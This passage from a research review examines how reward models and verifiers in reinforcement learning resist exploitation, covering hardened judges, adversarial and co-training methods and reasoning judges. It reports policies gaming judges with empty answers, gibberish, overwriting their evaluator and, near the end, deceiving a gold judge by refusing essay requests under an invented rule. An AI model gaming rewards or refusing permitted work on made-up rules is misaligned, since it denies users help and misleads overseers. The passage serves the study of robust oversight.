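| New | Multi-sub RM | 2.25% | 10.77% | 9.18% | 2.48% |
| New | Master-RM | 2.25% | 9.63% | 8.86% | 2.33% |

The new set has many more than ten strings, so higher error rates are expected. Comparing the two judges on the same strings shows what the 20,000 negatives changed. They removed nearly all the remaining errors on Zhao and colleagues' responses but hardly changed the error rate on the new ones. Master-RM rejects most of the new strings, but so does Multi-sub RM, so this resistance comes from the ordinary training data they share.

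The weakness may also matter less in practice than the bottom rows suggest. Li, Wu and Liu found that the strings fooled neither judge when appended to wrong solutions instead of submitted alone.

The two papers report different results for general-verifier, the judge that held up in one of Huang and colleagues' training runs. Zhao and colleagues report that it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions. In Li, Wu and Liu's tests, it accepted none of the same ten responses on that benchmark. Differences in prompt format may be the cause. Rates from separate papers are therefore hard to compare, although the four rows in the table share one setup.

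### Reinforcement learning against a hardened judge

Li, Wu and Liu also tested a hardened judge in reinforcement learning, the kind of test that Master-RM lacks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model, on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy forms, labelled "yes". The other half, labelled "no", included realistic wrong answers and strings from their adversarial search. They then used GRPO to train a policy against the original judge and against the hardened one, with ten random seeds for each judge on both MATH and GSM8K.

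With the original judge, five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed (the five mentioned earlier), as did three of the ten on GSM8K. With the hardened judge, none of the 20 runs did. If hardening had made no difference, the chance of all eight collapses occurring with the original judge would have been less than 0.2%. According to Gupta and Joshi, empty answers made up 88% of the wrong responses that the original judge accepted, and the policies converged on them within about 170 steps.

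Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of wrong responses accepted per run fell from 655 with the original judge to 42 with the hardened one. A few collapsed runs inflate the 655 average, and the median fell only about fourfold, from 168 to 40. The policy's true accuracy was 15.4% with the original judge and 19.0% with the hardened one.

This is the best evidence that contrastive negatives can protect a verifier of reasoning during training. The policy could have collapsed onto other exploits after the judge stopped accepting the usual ones, but it didn't in any of the 20 runs. That result is still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 14%. A new search also found strings that fooled the hardened judges on 8.75% to 31% of questions, so exploitable errors remained. Gupta and Joshi note that the result comes from one pairing of policy and judge. Li, Wu and Liu observed reward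 hacking with a 7-billion-parameter policy as well, and with general-verifier as the reward.

A run can also show no exploitation because the policy rarely or never tries the responses that would exploit the verifier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies with GRPO for 300 steps, using a language-model judge as the only reward. Every 10 steps, the researchers checked 200 answers against known solutions. They counted an exploit as found when its share of the answers was at least five points above the starting level at two checks in a row, so that the judge's initial errors would not be counted as hacking. In a positive control, a policy that had not been seeded with exploits produced only 5 responses of the relevant kinds in 76,800 samples, and exploitation never began.

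The time policies take to exploit a judge also varies widely. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, the earliest after 68 steps and the latest after 478, and never exploited the other two. A bias that goes unexploited in a 300-step run may therefore still be exploited later. Li, Wu and Liu's experiment can't show how long hardening a judge delays exploitation, because no run against the hardened judge continued until the judge failed.

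### When one repair exposes the next exploit

Removing exploits one at a time can fail to produce a usable reward. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) trained a policy to answer biomedical questions with a search tool. A GPT-based checker rewarded the policy when its claims agreed with the evidence.

The policy first cut its answers from an average of 394 characters to 130, because shorter answers make fewer claims that can be contradicted. A penalty for missing format tags and for answers under 50 characters brought the average up to 216. Then the policy stopped searching in 98% of samples and answered from memory. A bonus of 0.1 for searching raised the search rate to 96.6%, but the answers shrank again, to 141 characters. In another setting, the policy switched to Chinese until the researchers added an instruction to answer in English.

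These changes were to the reward and the prompt, not the checker's training, but a training pair aimed at one exploit has the same limitation. It changes only that exploit's score, so the policy can still find another. The paper calls the cascade structural and says that a KL penalty can't prevent it. That conclusion is too general to draw from one task, and the same paper reports that a checker with a more moderate signal avoided the pattern. Rahman and colleagues' format rules also held for the rest of their main run. The number of repairs a reward needs probably depends on how many easy exploits the policy can find, which nobody knows beforehand.

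Gupta and Joshi describe a different use of contrastive examples that doesn't change the verifier. Researchers used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in the policy's internal activations that tracks shortcut-taking. During training, they reduced the advantage of responses that scored high on it. On programming problems where the policy could overwrite its own evaluator, the share of hacked solutions fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

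### Reward models for chat

Researchers have tried more methods on general reward models, where the usual worry is that policies become wordy or sycophantic (agreeing with users to please them). RRM, an early example from 2024, adds answers from other questions to the training data. Later methods use penalties or choose their examples more carefully.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, introduced PRISM, which penalizes several shortcuts at once. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, introduced CausalRM, which tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features inside the model. They also describe a 2025 causal-reward method by Wang and colleagues, which uses maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that Veitch and colleagues used, to limit how much length,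 sycophancy or misleading concepts affect the score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, studied which tie pairs are worth training on.

| Method | Shortcuts that developers name | Policy training | Reported effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | None | DPO on general instructions, in Srivastava and colleagues' comparison | More comparisons won than with a plain reward model |
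| PRISM | Length, tone, sycophancy or any other measurable feature | Alignment of chat models | Less dependence on the named shortcuts |
| CausalRM | None in training; length and sycophancy in the tests | PPO on mathematics and on dialogue | Better results than with earlier reward models |
| Selective Tie Learning | Whatever a known edit changes | DPO | As much reduction in shortcut reliance as random ties gave, from fewer ties |

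PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older reinforcement-learning algorithm than GRPO. All four effects are improvements over a baseline. Such a comparison can show that a shortcut has less influence, but not where the reward and true quality diverge.

### What PRISM's penalties leave open

PRISM's training loss, in simplified notation, is

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\Delta_i-\lambda_1K_i)\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_{j}\rho_j^2$$

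For each pair $i$, $\Delta_i$ is the better response's score minus the worse one's. $K_i$ measures how similar the two responses are on the named shortcuts, from 1 if they match to almost 0 if they differ greatly. $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the scores and shortcut $j$ within a training batch, and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties.

The term with $K_i$ requires a larger score gap for pairs whose two responses have similar shortcut features, such as length. With $\lambda_1=1$ and a score gap of 1, such a pair contributes 0.69 to the loss, while a pair with very different shortcut features contributes 0.31. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which length can't explain the preference. But a bonus for length adds about the same amount to both scores in those pairs, so it cancels out of the gap, as it did in Crome's ranked pairs, and the correlation penalty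 has to remove it.

That penalty has two weaknesses for verifiers of reasoning. It doesn't account for whether a solution is correct, so, like Veitch and colleagues' simpler penalty, it can penalize an accurate verifier. A correlation can also miss nonlinear preferences. Suppose short, medium and long solutions are equally common and score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. The correlation between length and score is zero, but the policy would still learn to write medium-length solutions.

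Ye and colleagues point out that PRISM can account for any shortcut that a rule or a language model can measure, unlike methods that handle one shortcut at a time. The developer still has to think of each shortcut first.

### Can a reward model find the shortcuts itself?

CausalRM is meant to work without a list. It converts the model's internal representation of a response into two sets of features. The set that Yang and colleagues call causal determines the reward, and the other should hold irrelevant properties. A second scorer is trained to predict people's preferences from the irrelevant set, and training alters the features until that scorer fails. A reconstruction term makes the two sets together preserve the original representation, and an information penalty discourages unneeded information in the causal set.

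This design can't reliably distinguish causes from shortcuts. Suppose length predicts preferences in the training data. The second scorer could use length, so training pushes it out of the irrelevant set. The reconstruction term still requires the model to store length somewhere, so it ends up in the causal set. Only the information penalty works against this, and a shortcut can improve predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report lower sensitivity to length and sycophancy, perhaps because the information penalty removes shortcuts that add little once the model has better features.

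Their experiments are the most relevant of the four to reasoning because they include a policy trained on mathematics. Both the reward model and that policy started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The preference data came from problems in GSM8K and MATH, and the tests included five other sets of algebra and word problems. Because these problems have known answers, they give a more trustworthy true reward than a chat benchmark does.

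The result is harder to interpret because the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had already been trained on GSM8K and MATH. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which random rewards raised its accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. An improvement in this model is therefore weak evidence that the reward is good. Yang and colleagues' comparison with other reward models on the same policy is more informative, if the differences exceed the variation between runs.

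### Choosing ties by how badly the model fails them

*Selective Tie Learning* has no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, and the policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The researchers make a tie by applying a known edit to a preferred response that changes an irrelevant feature and leaves the quality about the same. The margin $m$ is the difference in implied reward between the two versions, which is ideally zero.

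Moya, Matlia and colleagues measure the policy's reliance on irrelevant features by how much those features contribute, on average, to squared differences in implied reward. They analyse a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features. If the edits vary in the same directions as the original data and follow a normal distribution, adding a tie with a small weight is expected to reduce this reliance in proportion to

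$$m\,\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right)$$

A tie has no effect if the policy already treats it as equal, and is valuable if the margin is large in either direction. A tie with a margin of 2 should help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2. Computing margins takes only the probabilities that the two models assign, so developers can rank a large pool with little compute.

The same idea could help with verifiers if a developer scored both versions of many solutions and trained on the pairs whose scores differ most. This would target the shortcuts the verifier currently relies on, and repeating the ranking after each round of training would update the selection as the verifier changes. The paper also cites a theoretical result that a model can keep relying on a shortcut even with unlimited data from the same source, which is why the method adds ties instead of more comparisons.

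But every tie comes from an edit that someone chose, so the ranking can't reveal an exploit that the edits don't produce. DPO in this setup also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, not from rewards for new responses that the policy generates, so the policy has no chance to discover a response that the implied reward overrates.

### What carries over from chat to reasoning

These methods should work better for reasoning than for chat in one respect. Some chat users want longer answers, so whether length is a shortcut there is partly a matter of taste. Two valid proofs of the same theorem deserve the same verdict whatever their length, so the right label for a tie is clear. In formal logic, a program can even check that an edit has left a proof valid, much as Chi and Wang used a prover to check their errors.

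Length, tone and sycophancy vary by degree and appear throughout ordinary preference data, so a penalty on them has plenty of examples to draw on. Most of the exploits that policies found in verifiers of reasoning hardly occur in ordinary solutions. They include a lone brace, random characters, an appended matrix problem, an empty answer and two words of introduction. If the training data contain no empty answers, a penalty on the correlation between length and score does not constrain how the verifier will score one. Removing a preference for long responses would not have prevented the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported either, because the responses their judge wrongly accepted were extremely short.

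Measures of success also differ. A chat policy that becomes somewhat less wordy has improved, even if the reward model still scores longer responses slightly higher. But GRPO can amplify a slight bias, so the same partial improvement in a verifier of reasoning may only delay hacking. Crome's test with harmful requests showed a similar pattern under selection. Compliance still rose, but more slowly than with the plain model.

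The negative examples that helped in reinforcement learning resembled what the policy later produced. Li, Wu and Liu trained their judge to reject short responses without content, and the policy's main exploit was giving empty answers. This suggests that the source of the negative examples matters more than whether the method is counterfactual, contrastive or invariant. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against such exploits during reinforcement learning. Each covered one task or a few models, and most tested a defence other than retraining the verifier on bad responses.

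## Does training against an adversary, or alongside the policy, work better?

Developers who use a fixed set of negative examples have to choose it before they know what a policy will exploit. They can instead have a model search for responses that the current verifier overrates, retrain the verifier on those responses, and repeat. In adversarial training, a separate model does the searching. In co-training, the verifier learns from the policy's outputs while the policy learns from the verifier's scores. Both methods update the negative examples as the verifier's mistakes change, so developers don't have to anticipate each exploit. In the three-outcome model, the search is for responses with a positive Δ, and retraining is meant to make Δ negative for each one.

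The responses that the search finds are hard to label. A response with a high score may be an exploit or may be good, and developers can't tell which from the verifier's score. They don't have this problem when they plant a division error in a solution, because they already know that the solution is wrong.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early version of this approach. The idea comes from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a trusted verifier with limited computing power. In the paper's game, the prover argues for a particular answer whether or not it is correct, so its messages help only as far as the verifier can check them. The analysis favours versions in which the verifier commits to a strategy before the prover responds, which is also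 the order of moves in reinforcement learning against a fixed verifier.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI language models to play the game on school arithmetic problems. In each round, they first trained a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a prover, which was prompted to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earned reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution when told to be helpful, and with an incorrect one when told to be sneaky. An answer key determined which solutions were correct. Each round restarted from the initial models, and only the provers' solutions carried over, as training data for the next verifier.

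To measure robustness, new provers were trained to attack the verifiers from successive rounds. Of the three attacks, two rewarded convincing wrong solutions, in different ways. The third rewarded only the verifier's score, as ordinary reinforcement learning would, and counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, attacks kept succeeding until round 4. When it had a hundredth, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps in any round after round 0, whose verifier had been trained only on ordinary solutions. This is direct evidence that training on an adversary's solutions can at least delay exploitation.

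The method didn't always work. A verifier as large as the prover became no more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings. Robustness also failed to rise steadily when the reward depended more on the helpful prover being right and the sneaky prover being wrong than on either being convincing. They think the two provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell their solutions apart without checking the mathematics. If they're right, an adversary can teach a verifier a new shortcut while removing an old one.

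The same work comes closest to directly comparing the two approaches. In one variant, the researchers dropped the roles, trained a prover on the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy collapsed, and retrained the verifier on solutions from the whole run. Over successive rounds, collapse generally took longer to occur. But these verifiers became more robust to the two sneaky attacks only some of the time, whereas training with the sneaky prover had raised robustness to all three attacks. This favours using an adversary explicitly trained to be wrong over waiting for the policy to find exploits by itself, though the experiments covered only easy problems.

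### Using disagreement to find exploits

There is no answer key for general chat. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore used disagreement between reward models to find bad responses. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversary to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores very low. The adversary's reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

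$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the other model's score. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses, and $C$ is a constant that keeps the reward low for responses below the threshold. The researchers set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. With $\lambda=10$, a response that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the other model earns 1 + 20, or 21. So the other model largely decides what counts as bad. With equal weights, the share of attacks that succeeded under a strict criterion fell from 93% to 16%.

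Disagreement is a useful sign of low quality only when it is extreme. Its correlation with the score of a trusted "gold" reward model was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the adversary's responses. Bukharin and colleagues therefore kept only responses with far more disagreement than usual.

They attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare each adversarial response with an ordinary one. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher but the human judges preferred the ordinary one. The last column shows results from the same test for a policy that had simply been trained on the reward for too long.

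| Reward model | What it overrated | Adv-RM | Overtrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

These percentages come from about 50 comparisons each. Model judges were less consistent. DeepSeek-R1 counted 71% of attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successes, while Llama 405B counted only 24%.

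To repair a reward model, the researchers ranked about 1,000 adversarial responses below ordinary ones, added these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policy worse, possibly because the adversary's responses were too similar.

They then trained policies with 8 billion parameters against the repaired models. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. Training was less stable when they averaged several reward models, penalized disagreement among them, or used RRM, which came closest. In a separate setup with a gold reward model, the policy's best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was delaying the policy's decline. The delay was also short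 in absolute terms, because policies trained on conventional reward models peaked after about 50 steps in one setup and 80 in the other.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that test alone would hardly have shown the improvement. The method also took about three times as much computation as conventional training.

Adv-RM can't find a flaw that both reward models share. In the setup with a gold reward model, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, so both probably learned any strong shortcut in that data. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that top-ranked reward models score some nonsense above good reference answers.

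### An adversary that corrupts single steps

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) brought adversarial training to PRMs in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. Their method, APRM, starts from written solutions in the MATH dataset. A generator rewrites a correct step to make it wrong, and the PRM judges the result. Both learn by reinforcement learning, with these payoffs:

| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's payoff | PRM's payoff |
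|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

Half of the PRM's training steps are original. The other half come from the current generator and earlier versions of it, so that the PRM keeps detecting errors it has already learned to catch.

The generator's errors became subtler during training. One problem was to find the chance of rolling a 2 on a die whose faces change after the first roll. The chance is 1/3 if the first roll is odd, which happens a third of the time, and 1/6 if it is even. The answer is therefore 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6, or 2/9. Early on, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out both chances correctly but took their unweighted average, 1/4.

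Juneja and colleagues used their PRM, APRM, to guide four language models through problems, with up to five attempts at each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing PRM, which was trained on data produced by tree search, and a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, which is outside the training distribution. But the individual scores they list give smaller gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points. Some of the printed averages don't match their own rows, including one of 72.6% for five scores that average 79.9%. The individual scores support the claim that the benefit is greatest on unfamiliar problems, since APRM was about 5 points better than its competitor on OlympiadBench but slightly worse on MATH500, which resembles the training data.

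The labels are a weak point. A program, which the paper calls an oracle, labels each rewritten step by comparing it with the original. It checks whether the wording is similar, whether the formulas and numbers agree, and whether the step breaks rules about units or the conditions of a theorem. The paper's printed formula labels a step wrong only if it fails every applicable check. The plain average in the die problem violates no rule about units, so the program actually used presumably does not require every check to fail. Comparing a step with a single reference can also mislabel a valid step that takes a different approach.

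Mistakes by the oracle affect both players. Suppose the generator applies a theorem where its conditions don't hold and the oracle fails to notice. The generator loses a point for "failing" to corrupt the step, and the PRM gains one for accepting it. Training would discourage the generator from producing this error and teach the PRM to approve it. The trained PRM did have such a blind spot. For example, it accepted the use of a convergence test for alternating series on a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suggest that their generator was too weak to produce such errors, but the oracle's mistakes could also be responsible.

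### APRM as a training reward

Juneja and colleagues also used their PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, training Gemma-3-12B with GRPO on the MATH dataset. The averages below cover five benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% |
| Final answer only | 49.8% |
| Final answer and the competing PRM | 52.5% |
| Final answer and APRM | 56.9% |

This suggests that APRM gives a more useful reward than the competing PRM, but it is little evidence of how long APRM would remain useful as training continues. The answer key remained part of the reward, and the paper reports only final accuracies, without a training curve that could show a later decline.

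The reward can also favor longer solutions, because it adds up the PRM's probabilities for all the steps. A solution with 10 good steps at 0.95 each gets 9.5 from the PRM, while one with 40 trivial steps at 0.9 each gets 36. Whether the bonus for a correct answer would keep the policy from exploiting this depends on the bonus's weight, which the paper doesn't give. Rahman and colleagues' policy exploited a similar reward by splitting its work into many small steps.

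### What the convergence theorem covers

Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. They also present a theorem that training converges to a unique equilibrium and that the distance to it shrinks at a steady rate. The argument relies on KL penalties and a bonus for varied outputs, which make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy.

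In a game whose payoffs don't sum to zero, that kind of concavity isn't enough in general. The penalties also have to outweigh the players' effects on each other, and the paper doesn't show that they do at the strength used, 0.01. The theorem concerns probabilities over possible steps, not the weights of a neural network. According to a footnote, gradient training may not find the equilibrium, and there may be no single set of weights that produces it.

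Even at the equilibrium, the PRM would be optimal only against rewritten reference steps, as labelled by the oracle. A policy in reinforcement learning can write many other things, such as an empty answer or a solution to a different problem.

### Cooper and the frozen verifier

Co-training doesn't need a separate adversary, since the policy is already searching for high scores. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested co-training with a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier that is given the reference answer. The verifier scored 89.4% on the mathematics part of VerifyBench, a fixed test, compared with 84.4% for the best xVerify model.

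At each training step, Cooper updates the policy with GRPO and then updates the verifier on a contrastive pair of responses. The better response comes from the policy and has been accepted by a rule-based checker. To make the worse one, an assistant language model rewrites that response to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong. This method takes advantage of the fact that the checker is usually right when it accepts an answer. On VerifyBench, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, although it accepted only 63% of the correct ones.

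Hong and colleagues compared this with training on the rule-based checker alone and with training on the same verifier held fixed. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B policy | Llama-3.2-1B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen verifier | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

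The two Qwen averages for the frozen verifier and for the policy before training are calculated from the individual scores, because the printed averages don't match them. With the frozen verifier, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to almost 1 around step 120 and its accuracy collapsed. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The frozen verifier's failure shows that discriminative verifiers aren't safe in general, even though xVerify survived Huang and colleagues' training run.

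The verifier's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7% throughout the updates. As with Adv-RM, a fixed test did not show the improvement that mattered in training.

The reason the updates helped is less clear. Hong and colleagues believe the verifier closed loopholes as the policy found them. But the policy's exploits never served as negative examples, because every negative was a rewrite of a correct solution. Perhaps the verifier's scores kept changing, so no single exploit worked for long. Or the rewrites may have copied the policy's current style, so the verifier learned that this style didn't indicate correctness. An experiment that updated the verifier with pairs collected before training could help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

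If none of the policy's solutions to a question passes the rule-based checker, Cooper can't make a pair and skips the verifier's update for that question. The verifier would therefore get no updates from a policy that used the same exploit in every solution. Since Cooper needs an answer key and a checker at every step, its practical gain is the half point over using the checker alone.

### RL Tango's fading step rewards

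*RL Tango* (2025) describes co-training with a generative verifier that judges each step and then the whole solution. Reinforcement learning trains this verifier too. It earns a reward when its overall verdict matches the answer key, with a bonus for correct formatting, and needs no labels for individual steps. The policy's advantage combines the answer key with the verifier's step judgements:

$$A=(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}$$

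In the GRPO runs, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. The verifier gets one update for every three policy updates.

After 200 policy updates, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. In a smaller experiment on joining the last letters of words, training with a frozen verifier ended with a lower score than GRPO without a verifier. That verifier was poor from the start, though, so the result is better evidence that bad step rewards hurt training than that updating a good verifier helps.

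*RL Tango* can't show how well a co-trained verifier withstands optimization, because the answer key always provided at least 90% of the weight in these runs. The paper also argues that a generative verifier is harder to hack because its sampled judgements vary. Huang and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since their fine-tuned generative verifier was the one that failed.

Co-training also soon taught the verifier to reject everything, because most of the policy's early solutions were wrong. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions.

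### Checking the verifier's critiques

In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues applied co-training to proofs. Mathematical experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier learned to predict those scores. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws it described.

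To close the loophole, the researchers also had experts grade the verifier's critiques, then trained a "meta-verifier" to predict these grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The critiques' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier graded the critiques both during training and in the final evaluation, so part of the rise could come from critiques that exploit it.

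The policy writes a proof and then an assessment of it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. If the verifier scores a proof 0, the policy can still earn 0.24 by describing the flaws accurately, but earns nothing by calling the proof perfect. This discourages the policy from claiming that a flawed proof is correct, although a bad proof that the verifier overrates still earns a high reward.

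As the policy improved, its proofs became harder to judge and provided new training data for the verifier. At first, experts labelled them with the help of the verifier's critiques. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. It generated many critiques of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every critique that reported a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the procedure gave the proof that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the procedure labelled the proof correct. The procedure discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

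Experts also graded some of the final proofs, so those results are good evidence that the policy learned to write valid ones. They judged its solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad complete and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. The system could generate about 8,000 candidate proofs for each problem and used the verifier's scores to select among them, so the verifier also held up under considerable selection pressure. The system's own verifier scored some other benchmarks, so those results are weaker evidence. Shao and colleagues report no run with a frozen verifier, so we don't know how much updating the verifier contributed.

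### What anchors the labels

Each of these methods needs a source of labels that the models in training can't easily change in their own favor. The source determines which mistakes retraining can correct.

| Method | Source of the labels | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game, *RL Tango* | Answer key | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Adv-RM | Another reward model | Flaws that both reward models share |
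| APRM | Comparison with a reference step | Errors that the comparison can't recognize |
| Cooper | Answer key and rule-based checker | Exploits unlike the rewritten solutions |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts, then repeated checks by models | Flaws that the models never notice |

Juneja and colleagues adapted Adv-RM to PRMs, which allows a rough comparison with their own method, APRM. With Gemma-3-27B as the solver, the adapted version averaged 59.9% and APRM averaged 81.8%. The adapted version used two PRMs trained on the same data with different random seeds, so they may have shared too many flaws for their disagreement to be informative. Juneja and colleagues may also have tuned the rival method less carefully than their own.

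A policy and a verifier trained together can develop the same errors if no outside source checks the verifier's labels. Suppose the verifier overrates a certain kind of wrong proof. The policy learns to write more of these proofs, the verifier labels them as correct, and retraining on those labels makes the verifier more confident. Both models' rewards rise and they agree more often, so the problem can't be detected from the training record, as Moya and colleagues' proof about monitors implies.

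Repeated checking helps only if it can overturn the verifier's usual verdict. Suppose each critique independently has a 20% chance of finding a real flaw in a proof. If the majority verdict of 15 critiques sets the label, the flawed proof will be approved 99.6% of the time, and retraining on that label will reinforce the mistake. If a single confirmed flaw is enough to reject the proof, it will pass only 3.5% of the time ($0.8^{15}$). DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure is closer to the second rule, so it can teach the verifier to catch flaws it usually misses.

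The stricter rule also increases false alarms. If 5% of critiques invent a flaw in a valid proof, there is a 54% chance that at least one of 15 will do so, and the meta-verifier then has to reject that critique. Extra checks don't help if no critique ever notices a particular flaw, because the procedure labels as correct every proof with that flaw and trains the verifier to keep accepting such proofs.

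Outside labels for a small sample could reveal such drift. In an earlier example, giving an evaluator the true answer to 1% of prompts prevented a collapse. For proofs, experts would have to grade new samples throughout training, including ones the verifier confidently accepts. Shao and colleagues compared their automatic labels with expert judgements and reported good agreement, but they don't give the agreement rate or say how they chose the proofs.

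## Does a stronger verifier resist better than a differently trained one?

Counterfactual and contrastive examples may matter less than how capable the verifier is or how developers use its score. Training data can make a difference, since Li, Wu and Liu's hardened judge held up longer than an unhardened judge of the same size. But a more capable verifier often holds up longer under optimization without any such examples. In Plesner and colleagues' programming runs, a 30-billion-parameter judge produced a much better policy than a 4-billion-parameter one.

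However, capability isn't the same as size. The judge that rewarded two words of introduction had 72 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges. One of the verifiers that survived Huang and colleagues' training runs had only 3 billion parameters. It was a discriminative model backed by a rule-based checker.

### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges resist optimization for longer if they reason before scoring. The true reward was the score, from 0 to 9, that a "gold" judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scores. Some learned to output a score directly. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning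 and were then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The researchers trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. The judge's score rose towards the maximum while the gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but none prevented the fall. Adding a KL penalty to runs with the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it either.

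With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. By the usual measure, these judges had withstood optimization.

But Liu and colleagues read the responses of one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade writing essays. It then printed a line marking the end of the response, added praise for the refusal and made up a rule that banned the request. The gold judge treated the made-up rule as real and leaned towards the top score of 9. The policy used this strategy in all of the more than 100 responses they inspected. The judge's instructions already warned about responses written to manipulate the score, and further changes to the instructions didn't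 help.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared responses on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. GPT-4.1 often treated requirements that the policy had invented as if the user had set them. GPT-4.1 and the earlier judge both come from OpenAI, so the trick may transfer less well to other model families. The two Qwen policies scored lower on this benchmark.

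The comparisons between judges help explain the result. Agreement scores measure how closely a judge matches the gold judge on a fixed test, corrected for chance, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell as the judge's score rose |
| The same, with scoring criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell as the judge's score rose |
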